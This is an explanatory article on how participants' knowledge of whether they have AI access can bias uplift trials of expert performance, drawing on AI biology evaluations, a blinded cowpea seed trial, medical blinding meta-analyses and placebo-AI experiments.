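# How knowing who has AI access biases trials of expert performance

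## Why participants in AI trials know which group they are in

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI group, which gets the system, or a control group, which does not. Both groups do the same task, and graders score the work. Uplift is the difference that access makes to performance on the task compared with a stated alternative, and it can be zero or negative. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the control group's average score from the AI group's. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who have run such trials and report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the trials increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating new models.

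AI trials borrow the randomized controlled trial from medicine. A drug trial can often give its control patients a pill that looks and tastes like the real one, so that nobody knows who has the drug. An AI trial can't do the same, because a biologist can see whether she has a chatbot or only a search engine. A trial whose participants know which group they are in is called an open trial, and that knowledge may change what they do. Someone without the AI may work harder to show that they can manage, or stop early because the exercise feels pointless. Someone with it may relax, or feel surer of the result than they should. Any change in effort, strategy or confidence that comes from knowing one's group, rather than from the tool itself, is a reaction to assignment. The scores reflect both this reaction and the tool's own effect.

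### A trial with PhD-level biologists

In April 2026 Anthropic described an expert trial in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's tests and risks. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours, within a three-day window, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding virology procedure, and none of them did any bench work. One group had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, another had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and the control group had only the internet. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has explained that the internet was chosen for comparison because it is the alternative people can reach most easily.

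Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric and counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and those from the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, though Anthropic judged the Mythos Preview group's work significantly better than the control group's. A 2026 literature review gives mean scores, as fractions of full marks, of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet only. If those figures are right, Mythos Preview raised the mean score by 0.27, to about 1.7 times the control score. Anthropic's written results are in critical failures, so the review is the only source for the two means. The trial had 28 participants, with 6 in the control group, 10 using Opus 4.6 and 12 using Mythos Preview. The review's count of 33 wrongly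 includes five runs in which the AI worked alone.

Anthropic's account of the trial does not mention whether participants were randomly assigned to groups, or what the organisers told them about the other groups. The groups probably did not all work at the same time, because Anthropic had already published the same figure of 6.6 critical failures for the Opus 4.6 group in that model's card in February 2026. If the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups worked in separate rounds, at least one of them is being compared with six control participants from a different round. Such gaps in reporting are common. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that with model cards it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done".

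### What random assignment guarantees

If participants are assigned to groups at random, neither group has an expected advantage in skill, experience, stamina or opinion of AI before the trial starts. The same is true of traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave the groups unbalanced, especially when they are small. In a control group of six, one person who scores 0.30 above the others raises the group's mean by 0.05. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone. With groups that large, the participants' backgrounds were well balanced.

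Random assignment cannot prevent differences that arise after participants learn which group they are in, so researchers have to keep the groups' treatment alike by other means. Hong and colleagues gave both groups 39 four-hour sessions, the same kind of laptop and the same laboratory equipment, and neither group had human guidance. But researchers cannot standardise how much a participant wants to do well once she knows her group.

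Control groups' scores vary with conditions unrelated to the AI. In earlier rounds of its virology trial, Anthropic gave participants two days in one round and four days in the next, and the control group with four days scored higher. The rounds also had different participants, so the extra time may not fully explain the difference, but Anthropic responded by comparing each AI group only with the controls from its own round. Even under the same time limit, group assignment can cause a similar shift within a single round if it changes how many of the available hours people work, and no separate control group exists to correct for that.

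A small shift in control scores can matter when a developer has set a threshold in advance. Before the November 2025 round with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered that an uplift of more than 2 times the control score would be an important signal of growing capability. The result was 1.97. The AI group's mean was 0.668, which puts the control mean at about 0.339, and a control mean just under 0.334 would have put the result above 2. (The February 2026 card lists the same AI group at 0.61, so the ratio has probably changed since.) Chance alone moves the mean of ten or eleven people by far more than 0.005, so it means little which side of 2 the estimate fell on. Larger trials reduce chance error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when knowing their assignment shifts most control participants' scores in the same direction.

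### Whom researchers can blind

Blinding means keeping someone from knowing which participants are in which group. It includes several precautions against different errors, and a trial can use some without the others.

| Who might know the groups | What that knowledge might lead them to do | In the trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Work harder, less hard or differently | Knew |
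| Staff who run the trial | Help or encourage one group more | Did not know, except two coordinators |
| Graders | Mark one group's work more kindly | Did not know |
| Analysts | Pick the analysis that favours a result | Did not know |

Hong and colleagues were thorough about the last three rows. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, and the staff could not see the list. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". The two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but took no part in assessing them, and the team mixed samples from both groups before measuring anything. The team also had the analysis code ready before learning which group each participant had been in. Hong and colleagues concluded that blinding the participants was infeasible, so they describe the trial as "investigator-blinded",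 which a quick reader could easily take to mean that participants were blinded too.

Blind grading doesn't correct for how participants react to knowing their group. Suppose a biologist in the control group loses interest and goes home after nine of her sixteen hours. Her protocol lacks the steps she would have added in the other seven. A grader who doesn't know her group will correctly mark it down for the missing steps, so the score accurately measures work that her assignment made worse. Likewise, if another control participant stays up late to beat the AI, the grader will see a better protocol and give it a higher score.

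Even graders are harder to blind in a written task. In the laboratory trial, instruments measured the cells and DNA that the novices handed in. But a protocol written with an AI model may contain phrasing that an experienced grader recognises as the model's. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview trial does not mention whether the graders knew which group each participant was in.

An AI trial can't disguise the tool from participants because using it is a large part of the work. They have to put questions to the system, read the answers and decide what to do with them. The AI group in the novice trial averaged 23 prompts a day. A drug trial can hide the treatment because swallowing a pill feels the same whatever it contains. The equivalent in an AI trial would be a fake assistant, which would also have to answer questions. A trained biologist would probably notice before long if its answers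 were useless, and useful answers would give the control group some uplift too.

Blinding the control group is no easier. A drug company can count on its control patients being unable to get the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot at home, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. Researchers therefore have to forbid AI use, and participants can tell from the rule which group they are in. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites and AI summaries on search pages, and also barred the control group from using LLMs for help outside the sessions. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to having done so occasionally. Before randomly assigning participants to groups, the researchers had given them all a four-hour course in using LLMs. This was a sound way to put everyone on a similar footing, but half of them then learned that they would spend eight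 weeks without the tool.

### What people who run these trials report

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 were familiar with this problem. They called it expectancy effects, meaning changes in performance or self-assessment that come from what a person expects the tool to do. They thought blinding participants was often infeasible because the exchange with an AI system is open, conversational and central to the task. A measured effect may therefore reflect users' expectations as well as the system's capability. The practitioners regarded blinding the graders and analysts as only a partial remedy. Paskov and colleagues class the problem as one that has precedents in other fields but for which the standard remedies fall short. They describe nine kinds of solution to the difficulties of uplift trials, but discuss only one, statistical analysis after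 the fact, in connection with expectancy.

These interviews are evidence that experienced people take the problem seriously, but they don't establish how large it is. Paskov and colleagues don't report how many interviewees raised expectancy, or estimate how far it had moved any result. The sample was also narrow. They interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached, mostly in the United States, and one was from an AI company. The interviews did cover relevant work, since 6 of the 16 studies discussed were about biology.

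Paskov and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the effect of participants' expectations is an error at all. People who use AI outside a trial also know they are using it, and their expectations shape how they use it. Someone who wants to predict how a new model will affect work in real laboratories may want to include that effect. This argument is reasonable for the AI group but much weaker for the control group, because a scientist who ordinarily works without AI has not just been randomly denied it, and is not writing a protocol for graders to compare with the work of people who were given it.

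### Why experts may react differently from novices

Most of the detailed evidence on participants in biology trials comes from novices. No trial of AI access with trained life scientists at the bench appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest recent study, described in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, involved written design work. Six PhD-level biologists were each paired with a specialist in using LLMs, and all six pairs had the AI and 16 hours to design a strategy in plant science. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the AI. Because there was no control group, no participants could react to being denied the AI, but the comparison relied on the graders' estimate instead of a measurement.

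Claims about how experts react therefore rest partly on argument. One likely factor is professional pride. Unlike a novice, a virologist has a reputation in cell culture to defend, and may well have heard that AI models are catching up. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. An expert in the control group might treat the trial as a contest, while one in the AI group might be reluctant to rely on the tool.

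Extra effort can also raise experts' scores more than novices'. In the novice trial, only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks, so participants could try much harder without changing the main result. A trained biologist who works another three hours knows what to check and can gain points in many places on a 96-point rubric. Habit may matter too, because a scientist who already uses AI every day loses a regular tool if assigned to the control group.

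Experts also enter a trial with opinions about how much AI helps. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to forecast the results of the novice trial. Most expected the LLMs to help more than they did. Hong and colleagues give the forecast success rates for the core tasks as 12.0% without LLMs and 27.0% with them, but in the trial access made no significant difference. A biologist who shares the forecasters' view and is assigned to the control group has reason to think she is at a large disadvantage before she begins.

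The novices had time to change their minds about LLMs. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that LLMs were helping them fell, while the control group's belief that LLMs would have helped rose. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is evidence against a large reaction to knowing their group in that trial, though people may misjudge their own effort. The biologists in the Mythos Preview trial had only three days, so they probably kept their initial opinion of AI for most of that time.

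## What an open trial's estimate contains

The uplift estimate from an open trial combines what the AI does with how people react to having or lacking it. A participant's undisturbed score is the score she would get, with or without the tool, if she did not react to her assignment. Each group's average is its undisturbed average plus its average reaction, so subtracting the control group from the AI group gives:

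observed uplift = undisturbed uplift + reaction in the AI group − reaction in the control group

Suppose biologists would average 60 points with an AI system and 50 without it if knowing their group had no effect on their performance, an uplift of 10 points. In an open trial, enthusiasm for the tool adds 3 points in the AI group, and the wish to compete adds 4 in the control group. The averages are then 63 and 54, and the estimated uplift is 9. If the control participants instead lose heart and score 4 points below 50, the averages are 63 and 46, and the estimate is 17, even though the AI is equally good in both cases.

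Only the difference between the two groups' average reactions affects the estimate. If everybody works harder and both groups gain 4 points, the estimate stays at 10. Opposite reactions within a group can also cancel out. If half the control participants gain 8 points through extra effort and the other half give up and lose 8, the average reaction is zero and the estimate is unbiased, though the wider spread of scores makes it less precise.

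If knowing who has AI access raises both groups' scores by the same amount, the difference between the scores stays the same but their ratio falls. Before its November 2025 trial, Anthropic registered as its signal an AI-group score twice that of the control group. Averages of 60 and 30 would meet that threshold. If extra effort raised both averages by 6 points, the difference would still be 30 points, but the ratio would fall to 66/36, or 1.83. Well-motivated participants could therefore keep a model below this kind of threshold.

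The equation is true by definition, but researchers can't solve it with the scores from an open trial, because those scores give only the observed uplift and none of the three quantities on the other side.

### Which way each reaction moves the estimate

Control participants who know they don't have the AI tool may work harder to match or beat the group that does, which is called compensatory rivalry or the John Henry effect. They may instead be disappointed and reduce their effort or withdraw, which is called resentful demoralization. Effort can also rise or fall in the AI group, since someone who expects the tool to help may persist for longer or may leave the work to it.

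| Reaction | Scores | Time taken | Estimate of the AI's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group tries harder because it expects the tool to help | AI group higher | AI group shorter | Too high |
| AI group eases off because it expects the tool to do the work | AI group lower | AI group longer | Too low |
| Compensatory rivalry | Control group higher | Control group shorter | Too low |
| Resentful demoralization | Control group lower | Control group longer | Too high |

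When the outcome is time taken, the signs in the equation have the opposite meaning because a lower number is better. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, a difference of −20. If rivalry cuts the control group's time to 90 minutes, its reaction is −10 and the difference shrinks to −10. This negative reaction makes the AI look less useful, but it would make the AI look more useful if the outcome were a score.

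The time column is based on the assumption that people use extra effort to work faster. But a proud biologist may spend longer checking her work. A discouraged one may hand in a thin draft early, which would shorten the control group's average time. Times are therefore hard to interpret unless the work has to reach a fixed standard before timing stops.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Ayoola et al., 2026) gives 33 guidelines for AI trials and lists things that can go wrong in them. It gives rivalry and demoralization the same signs as the table above. It also describes participants with AI access who try harder because they guess that the researchers expect them to win, and others whose excitement about a new tool temporarily improves their work. Its list of threats to internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference) omits the possibility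 that the AI group eases off, so researchers who use it as a checklist could overlook one way a trial can underestimate uplift.

Their entry on dropout appears to have the direction of the bias wrong. In their example, the AI's apparent effect grows when the control participants who find the tasks hardest leave, but losing them would shrink it. Suppose three control participants score 30, 50 and 70, for an average of 50 against the AI group's 60. If the weakest leaves, the other two average 60 and the uplift of 10 disappears. If the researchers instead count her score as zero, the control average falls to 40 and the uplift doubles to 20. The direction depends on who leaves and on how the researchers count missing work, a problem that also affects the best-known experiment on this subject.

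### A seed trial with and without blinding

*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) reports an open trial and a blinded trial of the same product, run side by side. In 2011, the researchers randomly divided 583 farming households in Mikese, Tanzania, into four groups of about 150 and gave them cowpea seed. Two groups were told whether their seed was an improved modern variety or the traditional local one. In the other two groups, neither the farmers nor the staff who dealt with them knew which of the two varieties the farmers had received.

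A seed is easier to disguise than a chatbot. The traditional and modern seeds were the same size and colour, except that the modern seed came coated in a purple powder that protects it from insects. The team dusted the traditional seed with the same powder and told farmers that they could not identify the seed by its colour. They used only undamaged seeds of both kinds, so that the powder's protection would not affect the harvest, and handed them out in closed paper bags. When they asked the blinded farmers which seed they had, 96% said they did not know, and half of the rest guessed wrong.

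All the farmers heard that the modern variety had done well in earlier trials. They had to plant all their seed on one plot without mixing in their own, and they could keep the crop. At the end of the season the staff visited each home and weighed the shelled peas. Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, gives the average harvests from the 2012 working paper in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*:

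| | Modern seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who knew their seed | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg | 2.7 kg |
| Farmers who did not know | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg | 0.5 kg |

In the open trial, modern seed appeared to raise the harvest by more than a third, but among the blinded farmers it made little difference. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested less than the other groups. Bulte and colleagues concluded that changes in effort accounted for the entire effect in the open trial. They could directly observe only a small part of the change, which was that farmers who knew they had traditional seed planted it on smaller plots. The survey did not capture the rest, which is discouraging for AI researchers who hope to correct for effort by logging hours or keystrokes.

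Özler raised two objections that weaken this conclusion. Modern seed in the local market is coated in the same purple powder, so the blinded farmers may have assumed they had been given modern seed. The fact that 96% said they didn't know which seed they had only partly answers this, because a farmer can be unsure and still think modern seed more likely. This belief would not bias the comparison between the two blinded groups, which had the same information. But it would mean that 9.4 kg is what traditional seed yields when farmers treat it as modern seed, so it is not their normal harvest from traditional seed.

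The model that Bulte and colleagues use to interpret their results lends this objection some support. It divides the harvest into parts:

harvest = baseline + D (with modern seed) + E × effort + I × effort (with modern seed)

D is the direct effect of modern seed, E is the gain from extra effort with any seed, and I is the additional gain from that effort when the seed is modern. Effort runs from 0, for farmers certain that they have traditional seed, to 1, for farmers certain that they have modern seed. The difference between the groups in the open trial is D + E + I. In the blinded trial both groups make the same effort, some level b between 0 and 1, so E cancels and the difference is D + b × I. Bulte and colleagues define the seed's true contribution as D + I, because farmers who adopt better seed will adjust their work to it. If E and I are both positive, the open trial's 2.7 kg is an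 upper bound on that contribution and the blinded trial's 0.5 kg is a lower bound.

Taken at face value, the harvests fit this model only if the blinded farmers worked as though they were sure they had modern seed. Farmers with modern seed harvested 9.9 kg whether or not they knew what it was. If the blinded farmers had made only a middling effort, the extra effort of those who knew must have yielded nothing, which contradicts the assumption that E and I are positive. The averages could also have matched by chance, since they come from groups of only 56 to 73 households.

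Özler's other objection concerns those small groups. More than half the households harvested nothing from the seed, because they never planted it or because the crop failed, and the averages leave them out. Özler put the losses at about 52% in the open trial and 60% in the blinded one. Both planting the seed and looking after it could depend on what a farmer believed about it, so the remaining households were no longer a random selection. When he counted the missing harvests as zero, the average for traditional seed was 3.5 kg in both trials, so the gap between those two groups disappeared. The average for modern seed was 4.6 kg in the open trial and 4.2 kg in the blinded one. This small gap was new, and one would expect it if farmers who know that their seed is good take more trouble over it.

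Counting failures as zero is the right way to measure what handing out the seed achieved. Measured that way, the open trial overstated the benefit by about 0.4 kg instead of 2.2 kg. The experiment is good evidence that open and blinded trials of the same product can give different results, but weak evidence for the often-repeated claim that effort explained everything.

### When a change in effort is sensible

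Even if one accepts the original harvests, they fit two accounts of what the farmers did. Perhaps those who knew they had traditional seed were disappointed and neglected it. If the blinded harvests were undisturbed, this reaction was 7.2 − 9.4 = −2.2 kg, and the equation becomes 0.5 + 0 − (−2.2) = 2.7. Or perhaps the farmers who knew they had traditional seed farmed as they do every year, and everyone who had, or might have, modern seed worked harder than usual. Then it was the farmers with modern seed who reacted, and the equation becomes 0.5 + 2.2 − 0 = 2.7. Researchers could tell disappointment from extra work only if they knew how much traditional seed yields when nobody has mentioned a better kind.

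Bulte and colleagues lean towards the investment explanation. They assume that farmers put their labour where it pays, and they distinguish this from the John Henry effect and from the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because researchers are studying them. Every household in the trial grew several crops. A farmer who thinks the seed is ordinary may sensibly plant it on a small plot and spend the time on something else. The cowpea harvest then falls, but the family may be no worse off, which is why Özler wanted to know the total value of all the crops.

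Biologists also have other uses for their time. Whether they should work more or less with an AI system depends on whether it complements their own work or replaces it. Suppose an hour's work earns 5 points without the AI and 6 with it, and everyone plans to work for ten hours. The scores would be 50 and 60. If the AI complements their work, the AI users decide to stay for an eleventh hour because each hour now achieves more. This raises their score to 66 and the estimated effect of the AI from 10 points to 16.

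In a second example, an AI system writes most of the protocol itself. Its users would reach 60 points if they worked for ten hours, but they stop after six with 57. The estimate drops to 7 points, and the score does not reflect the four hours they saved. In both examples, the estimate moves by several points although nobody is proud, resentful or hopeful.

Not all such adjustments are reactions to assignment. A biologist who stops after six hours because her draft is finished is responding to the tool, and her short day is part of the tool's effect. If she had decided on a short day before opening the tool, because she had heard that AI models write good protocols, she would be reacting to her assignment. Her hours would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know when and why she decided to stop early. The control group has no tool to respond to, so any change from how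 hard its members would otherwise have worked on the task comes from knowing their group.

Payment affects how much a control participant's effort depends on knowing that others have AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that proper incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. A control participant who earns money for every point has a reason to keep trying even if she thinks the AI group is far ahead. A single prize for the best protocol across both groups could discourage her, because she may decide that she has no chance.

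### Bias or part of the effect

Özler also objected to the word "bias". No government would hand out seed without telling farmers what it was, so in his view the open trial gives the estimate a policymaker in that region needs. Likewise, if a scientist tackles a harder problem or perseveres for longer because she trusts a new model, her laboratory still benefits from that work.

Medical researchers have a version of this disagreement. An explanatory trial tests whether one ingredient of a treatment works under ideal conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests what happens when doctors offer the whole package in ordinary practice. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) points out that if untreated patients drop out or look for help elsewhere, this is a source of bias in an explanatory trial but may be a consequence of the treatment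 policy in a pragmatic one.

There are still good arguments for treating expectation as a confound. People could have made the extra effort that comes only from optimism without the AI, and that effort takes time. Bulte and colleagues exclude it from the seed's true contribution for this reason. Ayoola and colleagues likewise warn that AI access may raise motivation and so distort estimates of productivity. Beliefs also differ between places and change over time. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lost some of their faith in LLMs within weeks. An uplift estimate that depends heavily on participants' beliefs may therefore be wrong a few months later, even for the same model.

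Which reactions to include depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. In the earlier example, the undisturbed scores were 60 with AI and 50 without, and reactions raised the AI group's score by 3 and lowered the control group's by 4. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last needs the undisturbed uplift of 10. The director of a research institute who is thinking of buying the model for everyone might reasonably use 13, the difference between keen users at 63 and ordinary unassisted work at 50. The open trial gives 17, which is wrong for both because it includes the control group's disappointment. A gap of 17 might appear only if the director bought licences for half the staff, and 4 points of it would be a loss to the people left out.

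For decisions about misuse, the relevant uplift is the difference between two groups of highly motivated people, because someone trying to make a biological weapon is presumably determined with or without an AI system. Discouraged control participants would perform worse than such a person working without AI, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Rivalry can lead to the more serious mistake of understating a dangerous uplift, because it can make control participants work harder than a real attacker would.

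### How much blinding matters in medicine

Most of the numerical evidence on open trials comes from medicine, where researchers have estimated the effect of blinding in two ways. The more direct way uses trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded comparison or an open one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 12 such trials, with 3,869 patients. Patients reported more benefit from treatment in the open comparisons than in the blinded ones, by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.71. A bias of that size would more than double the apparent benefit of a treatment whose real effect was 0.5 standard deviations.

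Ten of the 12 trials tested acupuncture, and each compared patients who had real acupuncture, patients who had a fake version that researchers presented as another real treatment, and patients who had none. The group with real acupuncture appears in both the open and the blinded comparison, so the measured bias is the difference between patients with fake acupuncture and patients with nothing. As with the cowpea harvests, we can't tell from this difference whether hopeful patients felt better or disappointed ones felt worse. The bias averaged 0.63 in the acupuncture trials. In the other two, which tested echinacea for colds and distant healing for chronic fatigue, it averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Patients probably expected less from those treatments and had less contact with the people providing them.

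In the ten longer trials, participants in open control groups were 79% more likely to drop out than blinded controls, though both rates were low, at about 7% and 4%. They also appeared to use more additional treatments, much as control participants in an AI trial might use a chatbot at home.

The other method is to compare blinded trials with open trials of the same treatment. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did this for 1,153 trials in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as MetaBLIND. They reported a ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 if open trials exaggerate the benefit and above 1 if they understate it. When patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio for trials that had not blinded them was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34). When blinded observers judged the outcome, it was 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39). Neither figure is evidence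 of bias on average, but the intervals are wide enough to include both substantial exaggeration and substantial understatement. When the team excluded trials with unclear blinding, the ratio for patient-reported outcomes rose from 0.91 to 1.10.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled 47 studies of both kinds. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, they found a ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.76 to 0.96) for trials that had not blinded patients, which suggests a modest exaggeration. They rated their certainty as low because nearly all the studies they relied on were open to bias.

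Imprecision alone can't explain the difference between these results. By the usual conversion, an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations corresponds to a ratio of about 0.36, far outside the MetaBLIND interval for patient-reported outcomes. The figure of 0.17 from the two trials without acupuncture corresponds to about 0.73, well inside that interval. Part of the explanation is probably that acupuncture is an extreme case, with needles, repeated visits and high hopes.

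The comparisons between trials have weaknesses that could hide a real bias. Blinded and open trials differ in other ways. If open trials tend to be pragmatic, with less control over whether patients follow the treatment, they may find smaller benefits for that reason. Some patients in blinded trials work out what they are taking. Researchers may also take more care to blind patients when they expect bias, leaving open trials concentrated where blinding matters least. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result and recommended that trials continue to use blinding.

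An average near zero can also result from biases in opposite directions cancelling out. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that open trials may overestimate effects in some circumstances and underestimate them in others. This is a concern for AI trials because both rivalry and demoralization are possible in the control group. An average near zero across many such trials would therefore be little help in estimating the error in any one of them.

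### Why task performance is different

The usual advice in medicine is that blinding patients matters more when they report their own symptoms than when someone else measures the outcome. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* (Wartolowska, Beard and Carr, 2018) divides outcomes into subjective ones that patients report, assessed ones that depend on an outside rater's judgement, and objective ones, such as body weight, that devices or laboratory tests measure. A protocol that blinded graders mark against a rubric would count as assessed, and the DNA that a novice hands in for measurement would count as objective. Both should therefore be fairly safe from bias in an open trial, according to the usual advice.

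That advice is about errors in reporting. A patient who knows she got the real treatment may rate her pain as 4 instead of 6 when her knee hasn't changed, and an independent measurement would correct this. Knowing her group can't change her blood chemistry much unless she also changes her diet or takes another medicine. But a biologist can change the quality of her protocol at will, so even an accurate grade includes her reaction to knowing whether she has AI access.

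The reassuring medical results for blinded observers therefore don't carry over to AI trials. The outcomes behind the MetaBLIND figure of 0.98 included deaths, strokes and findings on medical scans, which patients can't improve with a few hours of extra effort. Lack of blinding may bias even objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 82 drug trials and found that the ratio for trials with unblinded participants was 0.69 for objective harms and 0.66 for subjective ones. This again compared different trials, so something other than blinding may explain the shift.

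In the medical evidence, the closest thing to a performance task is a walking test from one of the acupuncture trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed. Assessors timed 560 patients with osteoarthritis as they got up from a chair and walked. Blinding the patients made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations), and the interval excludes effects much larger than 0.2 in either direction. The cowpea harvest is also measured objectively, and people can influence it too, but the open and blinded cowpea trials disagreed. One plausible reason is that the walking test takes seconds and involves few decisions, whereas a farmer makes decisions about a crop for months.

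Writing a protocol over 16 hours involves many such decisions, including which steps to check, whether to rewrite a weak section and when to stop. Reactions to assignment therefore have more chances to affect the result than in the walking test, but we can't infer from this how large their effect is. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against applying a standard correction even to medical trials. Correcting an AI trial's estimate by 0.56 standard deviations could make it worse, because the correction assumes that the open trial exaggerates the benefit. A control group determined to beat the AI would make the trial understate the benefit.

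## Expectation and confidence in the group with AI

A biologist who learns she will have an AI system for a difficult task starts work with some expectation of how much it will help. The resulting expectancy effect can raise or lower the uplift estimate, depending on what her expectation changes.

| What expectation changes | How this might happen in the AI group | Effect on the uplift estimate |
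|---|---|---|
| Performance at the same level of effort | She feels supported and concentrates better | Raises it |
| Effort | She works longer because success seems likely, or eases off because the tool seems to have the work in hand | Raises it or lowers it |
| Risk-taking | She tries an ambitious method or leaves out a backup step | Raises it if the gamble pays off on average, lowers it if not |
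| Self-assessment | She thinks her work is better than it is | Inflates only self-reported uplift, unless it leads her to stop early |

Risk-taking can raise or lower the average score, depending on the odds. Suppose a cautious protocol reliably earns 50 points, while an ambitious one earns 80 if it works and 20 if it doesn't. If belief in the AI leads people to choose the ambitious one, their average rises when that protocol works more than half the time and falls when it works less often. Either way, their scores vary more, which makes the estimate less precise.

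If participants have an inflated opinion of their finished work, it can't change a blinded grader's mark, but it matters when researchers ask them how much the AI helped. Some prominent estimates of AI's benefit come from such questions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites, as an example, an internal Anthropic study that reported a large self-assessed gain.

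### Experiments with AI that does nothing

The simplest way to isolate an expectancy effect is to tell people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. The tool then contributes nothing, so any difference in results comes from what people believe. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, in which participants had 45 seconds to rearrange a set of letters into an English word.

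The first experiment resembled an open trial, because participants heard about all three versions of the task and then learned which one they supposedly had. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order. Participants were told that in one version nothing adjusted the puzzles, in another a program made them easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and in the third an AI read the participant's heart rate and emotions through a webcam and chose puzzles to suit.

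The team recruited 369 people online and analysed data from 255. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the group with error-based help 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%, and neither difference from the control group was significant. People who thought the program was responding to their errors had higher expectations of their performance than the control group, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story didn't reliably raise expectations, so it was a poor test of how expectations affect performance. Given the spread of scores, the real effect of the error-based story could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5. Kosch and colleagues also excluded anyone who solved two puzzles or fewer, which would probably have removed participants who gave up early.

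The second experiment had 100 new participants, 75 of whom were included in the analysis. Each tried 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. This time the story about the AI raised their expectations. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without, but solved 24.5 with it and 24.3 without. Even this experiment could have missed a change of about two puzzles in the average, in either direction.

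In both experiments, however, people who expected more from the AI also did better with it, which Kosch and colleagues count as partial support for an effect on performance. In the first experiment, good puzzle-solvers may have been more confident to begin with. The second experiment removed that explanation by comparing each person's results with and without the supposed AI, and the correlation was still 0.28. But the researchers controlled only what people were told about the AI, not how strongly they believed it, so they can't establish that belief caused the gain.

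Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did find a small average improvement. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it had been. Electrodes on the participants' fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace of the task to their stress. The researchers told half of the 66 participants that the AI had improved performance in the past, and the other half that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone did the task with the AI supposedly on and supposedly off.

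Participants responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the AI "on" and 611 with it "off", and their accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4% respectively. Practice had a larger effect on speed, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first half of the session and the second. The gain with the AI "on" was no smaller among people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI, which counts against the theory that belief produced the gain.

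Both groups, including the one given the negative description, expected to do better with the AI on, and neither group outperformed the other. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people and measured only their expectations. The participants who had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing no longer expected the AI to bring them more correct answers, but they still expected it to make them faster and better overall. Telling an AI group not to expect too much will therefore probably lower its expectations only partly, and only if researchers make sure that participants have understood the warning.

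In Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, who worked on both studies, concludes that many experiments may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. This concern is reasonable for experiments that rely on users' opinions, but gains of about 1% in speed and less than one percentage point in accuracy are weak evidence of such a bias in experiments that measure performance.

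The most recent of these experiments found no gain in actual performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They told the students in one round that predictive AI was steadying the cursor, and in another that an AI was also using signals from a sensor under their other hand. They staged a small set-up error to make the story convincing, and no student suspected a trick. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

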